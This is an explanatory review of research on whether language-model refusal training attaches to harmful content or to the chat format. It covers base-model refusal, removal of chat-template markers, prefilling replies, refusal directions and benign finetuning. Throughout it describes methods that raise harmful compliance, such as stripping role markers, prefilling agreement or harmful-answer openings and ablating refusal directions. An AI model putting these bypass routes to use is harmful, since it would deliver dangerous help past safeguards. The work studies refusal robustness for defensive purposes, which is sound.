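# Does refusal training attach to harmful content or to the chat format?

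## What refusal training teaches, and the two things a model could learn from it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude refuses when it declines a request or withholds an action. Developers train language models to refuse requests for things like malware, threats or help with violence. In most of the training examples, a person asks for something in a chat and an assistant replies in ordinary prose that it can't help. But people also use these models to fill in database records, write code, translate documents and operate other software, and a harmful request can turn up in any of those settings. Whether the model refuses there depends on what it learned from its examples. It may have learned to withhold certain content in any setting, or only to decline certain requests when they are made in a chat.

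### From base model to chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts continuations well, and the result is called a base model. A base model has no fixed user and assistant roles. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training text.

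Further training turns the base model into a chat model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one example of this process in unusual detail. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies to example prompts. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and an automatic check or a second model scores them.

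Safety data is a small part of this. The supervised mix for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.27 million prompts. About 90,000 of them (4%) come from three safety collections, which also include harmless prompts. The preference mix has about 12,000 safety prompts out of 200,000. The reinforcement-learning data covers instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, but has no safety category.

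The small part has most of its effect early, during supervised finetuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released stages of the non-reasoning counterpart, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A judge model marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe, 3.0% after supervised finetuning and 3.9% at the end of the pipeline. The base model did not necessarily refuse all of the other 61%, because an off-topic reply gives no help and so also counts as safe.

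A chat model is still a next-token predictor. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The chat template adds special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A one-turn conversation becomes a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may carry on writing the user's message. Developers choose different markers, even when they start from the same base model.

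The chat template is the same for every request, and its closing tokens sit directly between the request and the reply, so every refusal in a chat dataset follows them. Because of this position, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions rely too heavily on the information the model gathers at those few tokens.

### What a refusal example contains

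A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a reply, sometimes very short, that declines it. The training set in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws each refusal at random from 20 stock sentences such as "I can't assist with that," and has two harmless prompts for every harmful one. Other datasets use longer replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides these into a refusal statement (the formulaic apology) and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

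Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum, which in words is:

L = α · Σ ℓ(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(answer | harmless request)

The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the target reply a high probability; in supervised finetuning it is the negative logarithm of that probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to the ordinary answers. No term in the formula represents harm, so the model can lower the loss by learning harmfulness or any other rule that separates the requests in the first sum from those in the second.

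Models do learn to refuse based on cues other than harm. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful request in their training set while keeping the rest of the wording. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals already removed declined 3.63% of these cleaned requests before refusal training and 71.37% afterwards, even though ordinary questions with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in training.

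Kim and Kim found a cue in the reply. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions after training on refusals with an apology and a rationale, and 71% after training on the rationale alone. The first version refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Both versions complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark, so AdvBench alone does not distinguish them. On a second harmful set, the rationale-only version complied with 6% of requests and the other with 2%.

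### Why the examples leave two lessons open

Those cues are in the wording of requests and replies. The same reasoning applies to the whole frame, meaning everything about a request except its harmful content: speaker roles, wording, output format, task and available tools.

The training data pair harmful content in an ordinary chat with refusals and harmless content with answers. Harmless content in other frames also gets answers, as in the roughly 670,000 coding examples in the Olmo 3 supervised mix, but harmful content hardly occurs in those frames. A model could therefore learn to refuse harmful content in general, or only when somebody asks for it in a chat. Both rules produce the same behavior on everything in the dataset and so have the same loss. Which rule the model learns depends on how easily the network comes to represent each, and nobody can determine that from the data. If anything,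 the data favor the unwanted chat-only rule, since every answered coding request strengthens the link between code and compliance.

Open datasets give some idea of how lopsided the frames are. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found that between 59% and 87% of prompts end in a command in three open post-training datasets, depending on the stage. The tool-use data for Olmo 3 includes conversations in which the assistant declines, but the reasons given in the Olmo 3 report are missing information or missing tools. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, says its data mix also needed ordinary instructions because the safety examples alone pair short task requests almost exclusively with refusals. A model could fit such data very well by refusing short task requests.

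The overlap is incomplete. WildJailbreak, one of the three safety collections in Olmo 3, contains harmful requests framed as stories and role play, along with harmless requests framed in similar ways. This varies the wording, but the examples generally keep the same speaker roles and a prose reply.

The question goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed "mismatched generalization" as one reason safety training fails. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training never touched. When a request draws on those abilities, the model responds without regard to safety. The paper's suggested examples included encoded text, other languages and unusual output formats such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The main models tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are several generations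 old, so their failure rates can't be used to infer those of current models. The hypothesis is still relevant, but it has to be tested on each new model.

Wei and colleagues give a second explanation, "competing objectives", in which the pressure to follow instructions overrides the pressure to refuse. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model refuses in prose but complies when the user insists on bare JSON. Its refusal training may not have carried over to JSON, or the formatting instruction may have overridden a refusal it would otherwise have given. Refusal examples in JSON would address the first case, while the second might require an accepted way to decline within the format.

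### Three hypotheses

Write P(refuse | content, frame) for the probability that a model refuses a given content in a given frame.

Under content-bound refusal, this probability depends on the content alone: P(refuse | content, frame) = g(content), for every frame. Under frame-bound refusal, the probability is high for harmful content in the frame used in training and falls as the frame moves away from it, with the content unchanged. (An extreme version, in which the frame alone decides, is plainly false, because chat models answer most of what people ask them in chats.)

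A third possibility is that the model recognises harm in every frame but turns it into refusal more readily in some. In a simple threshold version, the model refuses when s(content) + b(frame) > t, where s is an internal harm score, b is the frame's push towards refusal, and t is fixed. Klerings and colleagues report a pattern of this kind for grammar. A harm detector fitted to commands kept an accuracy of about 70% on other sentence forms, while refusal varied widely. This possibility also fits earlier work they cite, which found separate internal representations of harmfulness and refusal.

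| Hypothesis | Harmful content stays, frame changes | Frame stays, content becomes harmless | Harm signal inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-bound refusal | Refusal rate does not move | Refusal disappears, whatever the frame | Present in every frame |
| Frame-bound refusal | Refusal rate falls with distance from the training chat | Refusal mostly disappears in chat, and there was little to lose elsewhere | May fade along with refusal |
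| Harm recognised, refusal uneven | Refusal rate falls in some frames, least for the most blatant content | Refusal mostly disappears, but borderline harmless requests still meet it in frames where b is high | Present even where the model complies |

The last two rows can produce the same refusal rates on harmful requests, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. Equal rates in two frames don't establish the first row either, because if a model refuses everything on an easy benchmark in both, the benchmark can't reveal a real difference between the frames. A fall in refusals may only mean that the model is bad at the new task. A proper test therefore puts both harmful and harmless content into each frame.

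### The parts of a frame

People sometimes put the frame-bound hypothesis as a claim that refusal belongs to the "conversational register". Register is a style of language, such as conversational prose, a command, a description or code. The difference between a chat and, say, an automated billing system involves a good deal more than style, and its parts can vary separately:

- speaker roles: whether the text marks a user and an assistant at all
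- grammar of the request: a command, a question, a plain statement
- output format: prose, JSON, a program
- task: composing something new, or translating, summarising or sorting text that the user supplies
- available actions: whether the model can only write, or can also make a tool call, a structured output that makes outside software carry out an action
- position in the reply: whether the model is choosing its first word or continuing a prefill, which is text placed at the start of its reply

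Treating these parts of the format as one hides which of them caused a result. Suppose a model is asked for a phishing email, first in a chat and then as one field of a JSON record. The output format changes, and so does the opening of the reply, because a JSON record starts with a bracket and leaves no natural place for "I'm sorry". Constrained decoding, where software rules out any token that would break the format, makes that apology impossible. If the request also changes from a command to a description of the field, its grammar changes too. Any of these changes could cause a drop in refusals, and each needs a different fix. Two of them could also have opposite effects and leave the overall refusal rate unchanged.

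Some changes of frame also change the content, or at least the harm. Translating a threatening letter gives the user less than composing one, because the letter already exists. Sending the letter through a tool call does more harm than only writing it. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to translate a letter it would refuse to write, so anyone comparing refusals across tasks or actions has to argue that the harm stayed equal. This is much easier to argue for changes in grammar or output format.

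### How studies measure refusal

The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Latif and colleagues define their unsafe rate as the average of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts over prompts and sampled replies, and they stress that it depends on the judge, the prompts and the settings. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. For example, Klerings and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of ten attempts produces a harmful answer. By that measure, a model that complies with a request 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, would score about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

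Failing to refuse is also different from complying. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used two scores. One comes from searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other from a classifier that labels the reply as harmful or not. The phrase search is unreliable outside chat because its phrases come from prose refusals. If a model declines by leaving a JSON field empty, the search misses the refusal.

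Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Studies report its rate alongside the rate of compliance with harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the second measure.

Other tools look at the model's internal state, the list of often thousands of numbers that it computes at each token and each layer. Average the states for harmful requests to get m1, average those for harmless requests to get m0, and take the difference in means:

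r = (m1 − m0) / |m1 − m0|

Dividing m1 − m0 by its length, |m1 − m0|, gives a vector r that has length one and keeps only the direction. The projection of a state x onto r, written r · x, is a number that measures how far x lies along that direction. For example, suppose each state has only two numbers, with m1 = (4, 3) and m0 = (1, −1). Then m1 − m0 = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A new state (2, 1) has projection 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which lies between the projections of the harmless average (−0.2) and the harmful average (4.8).

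Arditi and colleagues computed such directions in 13 chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens after the request. They called each one a refusal direction because adding it to a model's internal state made the model refuse harmless requests. But they computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the averages confound harm with refusal, just as the training data does. Researchers can separate the two by comparing refused requests with answered ones while holding harm constant. For any published direction, it helps to check which two groups were averaged.

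Cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), compares two vectors by angle and ignores their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. It can show whether a harm direction found in chat resembles one found in code. The harm detector of Klerings and colleagues also uses it, and labels a request harmful if its state is at least as similar to the harmful average as to the benign one.

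AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To illustrate the third hypothesis, suppose harmful and harmless requests project at 5 and 1 in chat, and at 3 and −1 in code. AUROC is 1 in both frames, but a model that refuses above 4 will refuse the harmful request only in chat.

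A high AUROC does not show what a probe's score depends on. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, that seemed to detect malicious input almost perfectly. They did poorly once the experiments controlled for surface patterns, because they had learned instruction phrasing and trigger words. A probe meant to detect harm should therefore also be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with the same phrasing, in frames it was not trained on.

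## Base models, chat models and the tokens that mark the assistant's turn

Developers use chat examples to teach refusal to a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text. Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training, so the chat examples are not the only source of refusal. Chat models tend to refuse less often without their template, but the drop varies a great deal between models and is close to zero in one of them, so refusal doesn't always depend on the chat markers.

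### Refusal before safety training

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in base models. They extracted the direction from each of four chat models, then ran the chat model and its base model on harmful and harmless instructions. At the last token, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the model's internal state. They gave the base models each instruction followed by a line break, without chat markers. The similarity was still high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training repurposes a direction that base models already have.

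Since that direction mixes harm with refusal, a base model could match it just by representing that a text is about bombs or blackmail, which helps to predict the text that follows. The appendix is good evidence that base models have a harm direction but no evidence that they refuse, and Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found otherwise in *Base LLMs refuse too*, an Alignment Forum post. They gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, another standard benchmark. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase, so they may have missed some refusals from the base models.

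The gap between 48% and 3% means that these base models were already responding to content, but Kissane and colleagues marked a user's turn and an assistant's turn in every prompt. Qwen's own chat template worked on its base model. Gemma's mostly produced repetition or nonsense, so they altered it slightly, and for LLaMA they used plain text labels. With these labels, a base model predicts what somebody called an assistant would write. One commenter on the post remarked that it would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The 48% therefore applies to chat-like prompts, and the study did not test base models on the same content outside that format. Small edits to the prompt, including a few words supplied at the start of the reply, also change a base model's output a lot, and Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates.

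They also checked whether base and chat models refuse through the same internal mechanism. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model to the base models' internal states raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. In those two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

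The base models could have picked this up from chatbots, though. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and web text collected since then contains many of its replies, including refusals. Lawrence Chan commented on the post that models labeled "base" may also have been trained on more than ordinary web text. The pretraining data for Qwen 2 included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the data for Qwen 1.5 may have been similar. Google filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" out of the data for Gemma 2. A filter like that could remove harmful answers but leave refusals, which would make refusal the more likely continuation.

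LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data predates ChatGPT. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion under the post, Pythia 12B, an older model with a public training set, refused 13% of the time and produced a good deal of nonsense. So a model can learn to refuse without having seen ChatGPT's output. That isn't very surprising, since assistants in ordinary text sometimes refuse improper orders.

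LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often made it claim that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help. Removing the direction did not stop its refusals, although this worked on the other two base models. Contaminated data therefore doesn't explain why base models refuse at all, but it may well explain why newer ones refuse like chatbots and through the same mechanism. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could also explain the difference, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

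Later evidence makes the boundary between pretraining and safety training seem even less clear. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found refusals in pretrained Qwen models. It reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, refused 40% of harmful requests in a test designed to get around refusal. The model's instruction data may have contained refusals, and some developers now deliberately include safety data in pretraining. Finding out what a round of safety training taught a model therefore requires measuring the model before that round, in the same frames.

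Chat training may also change where in the prompt the signal appears. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that a refusal-related neuron in Qwen3 fires on harmful words in most of the base models examined, and strongly at the start of the assistant's turn in the chat models.

### Taking the template away from a chat model

The chat markers are the easiest part of the frame to vary, because a researcher can delete them without changing the request or its potential harm. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small chat models with and without the markers: LLaMA 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used five prompts for each of 320 harmful behaviors from the HarmBench benchmark, and a classifier judged whether each reply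 carried out the harmful request.

| Format of the request | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.18% | 17.69% | 11.56% |
| Without sequence and turn-boundary markers | 16.38% | 32.44% | 15.69% |
| Without role markers | 22.31% | 48.75% | 17.81% |
| Plain-text headings instead of the template | 35.44% | 33.94% | 17.75% |
| Raw query | 35.69% | 32.13% | 14.50% |

The rate of compliance with harmful requests nearly triples for LLaMA and nearly doubles for Qwen when the raw query replaces the full chat template. If refusal depended only on harmful content, the rate would not change, so some of the refusal in these two models depends on the chat format.

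It is harder to work out how much of the refusal behavior depends on the chat format. LLaMA produced no harmful answer to about 64% of the raw queries, but some of those replies may have been continuations of the user's text or off-topic text rather than refusals. Refusals may therefore have fallen by more than compliance rose. Testing a version of the same model with its refusals removed would help, because its compliance rate on raw queries would show how often the model can give a harmful answer in that format.

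Qwen's rates also don't rise steadily as more of the template is removed. Its worst result, 48.75%, comes from removing only the role markers, and the raw query does considerably better. Gemma shows a milder version of the same pattern. One possible reason is that a partial template resembles neither a chat nor ordinary text, while a bare request resembles something from pretraining. These numbers don't fit a simple version of the frame-bound hypothesis, in which refusal weakens with each step away from the training format. Budathoki and colleagues found no single marker that accounts for the effect across the three model families.

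Gemma's rate is only 2.94 points higher without the chat template. With 1,600 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of a point or two, and more if the five prompts for one behavior tend to succeed or fail together. So a model can learn to refuse in chats and still refuse nearly as well without the chat markers.

Gemma's result doesn't show that its refusal depends entirely on harmful content, though. A query without chat markers is still a request in plain language, often a direct command, and a chat model may still treat it as a user's turn. The comparison doesn't change the grammar, the task or the prose form of the reply. Google's filtering of the pretraining data may also have left Gemma less able to give harmful answers, which could explain a low rate of such answers as easily as refusal could.

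Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat with and without its chat markers. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests that they assembled from categories where models tend to fail, the model complied with 2.75% of the requests inside the markers and 11.75% without them. On AdvBench, which was too easy to reveal the difference, it complied with 0.19% in both formats.

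### What happens at the assistant's turn

In a language model, each token's internal state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The markers that open the user's turn come before the request, so only the fixed tokens after the request can carry information about it. Leong and colleagues call these later tokens the template region, and tested their idea that safety decisions depend too much on it.

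Their main tool was attention, the mechanism by which a token's state draws on the states of earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, and each one spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. For one head and a region R, which is either the request or the template region, let α(R) be the weight that the last token before the reply gives to R, averaged over many inputs. The attention shift is

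δ(R) = α(R, harmful) − α(R, harmless)

For example, if a head puts 0.30 of its attention weight on the template region for harmless requests and 0.45 for harmful ones, the shift is +0.15. Leong and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so length could not explain the difference. They computed the shift in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. In all six, some heads put markedly less attention on the request and more on the template region when the request was harmful.

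Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether that information affects the outcome. So Leong and colleagues also compared how much the states in the template and in the request influence the model's initial choice between complying and refusing. The template states had more influence.

Some of this would be true of any decision about the reply, including its language or tone, because the template region comes immediately before the first word and any such decision must pass through it. The attention shift is a more specific finding because it comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests under the same template.

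Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, also found a strong signal of harmfulness in the assistant header, the group of markers that opens the assistant's turn. They inserted a header at various points in harmful and harmless replies and trained linear classifiers on the model's state there to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. Across several model families, these classifiers were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. Classifiers that used the last ordinary word of the reply were consistently less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the role word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals, while an inserted line break was much less informative.

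A classifier this accurate may be exploiting surface differences between the harmful and harmless conversations, as *False Sense of Security* found for other probes. But the header and the line break came after the same conversations, so surface differences alone can't explain why the header did better. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the header partway through a harmful reply, the model often began to refuse. They attribute this to training, in which the header repeatedly comes directly before refusals. On their account, the header has become a cue for judging whether to refuse, even where no new turn should begin.

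Gemma 2 2B is also one of the six models in the study by Leong and colleagues. Its safety decision depends heavily on the template region when the template is present, yet it complies with harmful requests only slightly more often when the template is absent. These results are compatible because some token always comes last before the reply, and in a raw query the end of the request takes that position. Gemma can apparently make much the same decision there, whereas LLaMA and Qwen do so less reliably. Finding where a model makes its decision is therefore not enough to establish that it needs those particular tokens, which requires removing them and counting refusals.

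### Harmless training in one format

Another way to test what refusal is attached to is to weaken it and compare the effect across formats. Further finetuning of a chat model on harmless, unrelated data often weakens refusal by accident, making the model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. If refusal depended on content alone, it should weaken equally in every format.

Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They used the three chat models in the table above as students and trained them on about 11,400 ordinary instructions with answers, weighting the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. They trained each student twice from the same starting point, once with the data in its chat template and once with the data as plain text. The next table gives the change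 in harmful compliance on HarmBench, in percentage points.

| Student and training format | Tested in the chat template | Tested on raw queries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, chat | +27.57 | +4.12 |
| Qwen, chat | +13.12 | +0.62 |
| Gemma, chat | +8.00 | +2.50 |
| LLaMA, plain text | +17.63 | −7.50 |
| Qwen, plain text | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Gemma, plain text | +2.69 | +1.56 |

After training in chat format, all three models lost far more refusal in chat than on raw queries, and they ended up with similar compliance rates in both formats. LLaMA complied with 39.75% of the harmful prompts in chat and 39.81% as raw queries. For Qwen the rates were 30.81% and 32.75%, and for Gemma 19.56% and 17.00%. The template had given LLaMA and Qwen considerable extra protection, and training on harmless data in that template removed nearly all of it. In the threshold model, this looks like the chat frame's push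 towards refusal, b, fell to about the level of a raw query, while the harm score s didn't change.

LLaMA after plain-text training is the exception. It became much more compliant in the chat template, which it had not seen during this training, and less compliant on raw queries, the reverse of what one would expect if damage stayed in the format that caused it. This may be a quirk of one training run, however. Two other distillation objectives, also in plain text, left LLaMA's compliance in chat at about 12.5%, and ordinary supervised finetuning left it at 12.19%, practically where it started. With the same two distillation objectives, chat-format training raised LLaMA's rate to about 26.5%. That is an increase of 14 points instead of 27.57, the largest figure in the table, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

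The teacher's format also matters. When only the student used the chat template, compliance on HarmBench rose by 1.26 points for LLaMA and 1.19 for Gemma. The large losses of refusal came when the student and teacher both used it.

The results on SORRY-Bench are less tidy. They compare the chat template with a plain-text format that has headings for the instruction and the response. Training in the chat format raised compliance in both formats, and raised it more in plain text. Gemma's compliance rose by 35.32 points in chat and 51.59 in plain text, LLaMA's by 4.14 and 19.24, and Qwen's by 4.70 and 9.17. Training in plain text raised compliance in that format by 12.73 to 21.07 points, but changed it in chat by only −1.36 to +3.14 points.

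On this benchmark, training in either format weakens refusal in plain text, while refusal in chat is weakened mainly by training in chat. That would make sense if refusal were already weaker outside the chat template, so that the model only narrowly refused many plain-text requests and a small change from training in any format was enough to make it comply.

Lyu and colleagues had found much the same in Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured harmful compliance on DirectHarm4:

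| | Tested with chat markers | Tested without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.75% | 11.75% |
| Finetuned with chat markers | 11.00% | 34.08% |
| Finetuned without them | 7.83% | 40.08% |

In each column, the model trained in the format of the test has the highest rate, so in that sense the damage follows the format. But the model finetuned with chat markers still complied about three times as often without them as with them, so the damage from finetuning in chat is not limited to chat.

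The gain in mathematics carried over between formats more fully than the rise in harmful compliance. When tested with chat markers, the model solved 20.32% of the problems before finetuning, 33.39% after finetuning with the markers and 31.94% after finetuning without them. Finetuning without the markers thus produced nearly 90% of the gain in mathematics seen with them, but about 60% of the rise in harmful compliance. Based on this difference, Lyu and colleagues recommend finetuning without a safety prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request that tells the model to behave safely, and adding it only when the model goes into use. Llama 2 complied with 18.08% of the harmful requests when the prompt was present both during finetuning and in use, and with 1.08% when it was present only in use. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, the corresponding rates were 27.00% and 4.50%.

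Budathoki and colleagues also computed each student's refusal direction before and after distillation, using the chat template for the input both times. After plain-text training, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the old one. After chat-format training, the similarity fell to 0.75 for LLaMA, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma, and harmful and harmless requests lay closer together along the direction. Part of this change may be unrelated to refusal. The harmless requests in the calculation came from the dataset that the students had trained on, so chat-format training could have moved the average for harmless requests just by teaching the model those tasks in that format.

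*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a larger study, avoids that problem by fitting linear probes for harmfulness on each original model and applying them unchanged to its finetuned versions. It covers 138 finetuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on five harmless datasets. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. The shift was larger in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more, and it was largest for the requests that the models went on to fulfil.

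## The first words of the reply

A chat model predicts the first word of its reply at the last token before the reply. That word matters more than most, because it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts every later token. A small change in how a reply begins can therefore determine the rest of it. For example, the likely continuations are refusals after "I'm sorry, but" and mostly answers after a cheerful agreement.

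### What a prefill tests

Let x be the request, c the opening of the reply and y the rest. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Summing over all possible openings gives the probability of a harmful reply:

P(harm | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(harm | x, c)

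Suppose a model opens 99% of its replies to some request with an apology and 1% with an agreement. It never gives harmful help after an apology, but does so 80% of the time after an agreement. Its harmful-compliance rate is therefore 0.8%, which looks very safe. Training achieved this rate entirely by changing how the model opens its replies, and barely changed how often it gives harmful help after a given opening.

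A prefill fixes c, so it measures the second factor directly. The request, speaker roles and template stay the same, and the only change is that the model can't open with a refusal. If refusal depended entirely on content, the model would break off soon after the prefilled words.

A prefill can be a few words of agreement or apology, or it can be the first part of a harmful answer. The second kind exposes the model to more harmful content and also writes part of the answer for it, so a high compliance rate after a long prefill of this kind partly reflects how much help the model got.

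### Shallow alignment

The best-known evidence, on models from 2023 and 2024, is in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then started the corresponding base models' replies with such phrases. Llama 2's harmful-compliance rate fell from 68.6% with no prefill to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A few opening words can therefore give a base model most of the apparent safety of a chat model, without any change to the network.

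They also looked for where chat training had changed the models. They gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_chat(v) · log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models make the same prediction. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Some of that early difference may be stylistic, since chat models also open harmless answers in their own way. But the small divergence later on means that a chat model some way into a harmful answer predicts much the same words as a model with no safety training.

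Prefilling the reply confirmed this. When its reply began with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 42.1% of the requests. With 40 tokens, it complied with 57.0%, not far below the base model's 68.6%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, it hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for continuing one. The position of the refusal, like other parts of the chat format, therefore stays constant across the training data.

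The same study found that finetuning damages refusal largely by changing the first few words of the reply. Ordinary finetuning on SAMSum, a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries, raised Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes, compliance rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well. Gemma hardly lost any refusal on this dataset with either method. Changes to the first words may also explain some of the refusal lost to harmless finetuning in the chat template, although nobody has applied the penalty in those experiments.

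### Openings that change what a base model refuses

HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so the base-model result can't show whether the model also refuses safe requests. Wang and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language. They ran the base version of Olmo 3 7B with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, supplied different openings for the reply, and sampled eight replies per request. A classifier then labeled each reply for refusal and for harm.

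| Start of the reply | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| An agreement | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| An acknowledgement, on the same line | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| The same acknowledgement, in a new paragraph | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

When its reply starts with an apology, the base model refuses almost everything, including a question about stopping a Python program. So the low harmfulness that Qi and colleagues measured after apologies is weak evidence that a base model can judge content, since the model may just have been continuing the apology.

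When no opening is supplied, though, Olmo refuses ten times as many unsafe requests as safe ones, much like the older base models that refused harmful instructions before any safety training. Part of this difference comes from how the model opens its reply. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most likely openings, the apology ranked sixth for unsafe requests and was not on the list for harmless ones. The content of the request influences the opening, which then strongly influences whether the rest is a refusal.

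The last two rows of the table are harder to explain, because the word is the same in both and only the punctuation and spacing before it differ. When the word is on the same line, the rate of harmful replies is 42.4%, and the model tends to go straight into an answer. When the word starts a new paragraph, the rate is 0.2%. There, the word prompts the model to reason first. It restates what the user wants, often notes that it is dangerous or illegal, and then declines. The new-paragraph version also refuses safe requests less often than the base model with nothing supplied, so it makes the model better at telling harmful requests from safe ones instead of simply more cautious.

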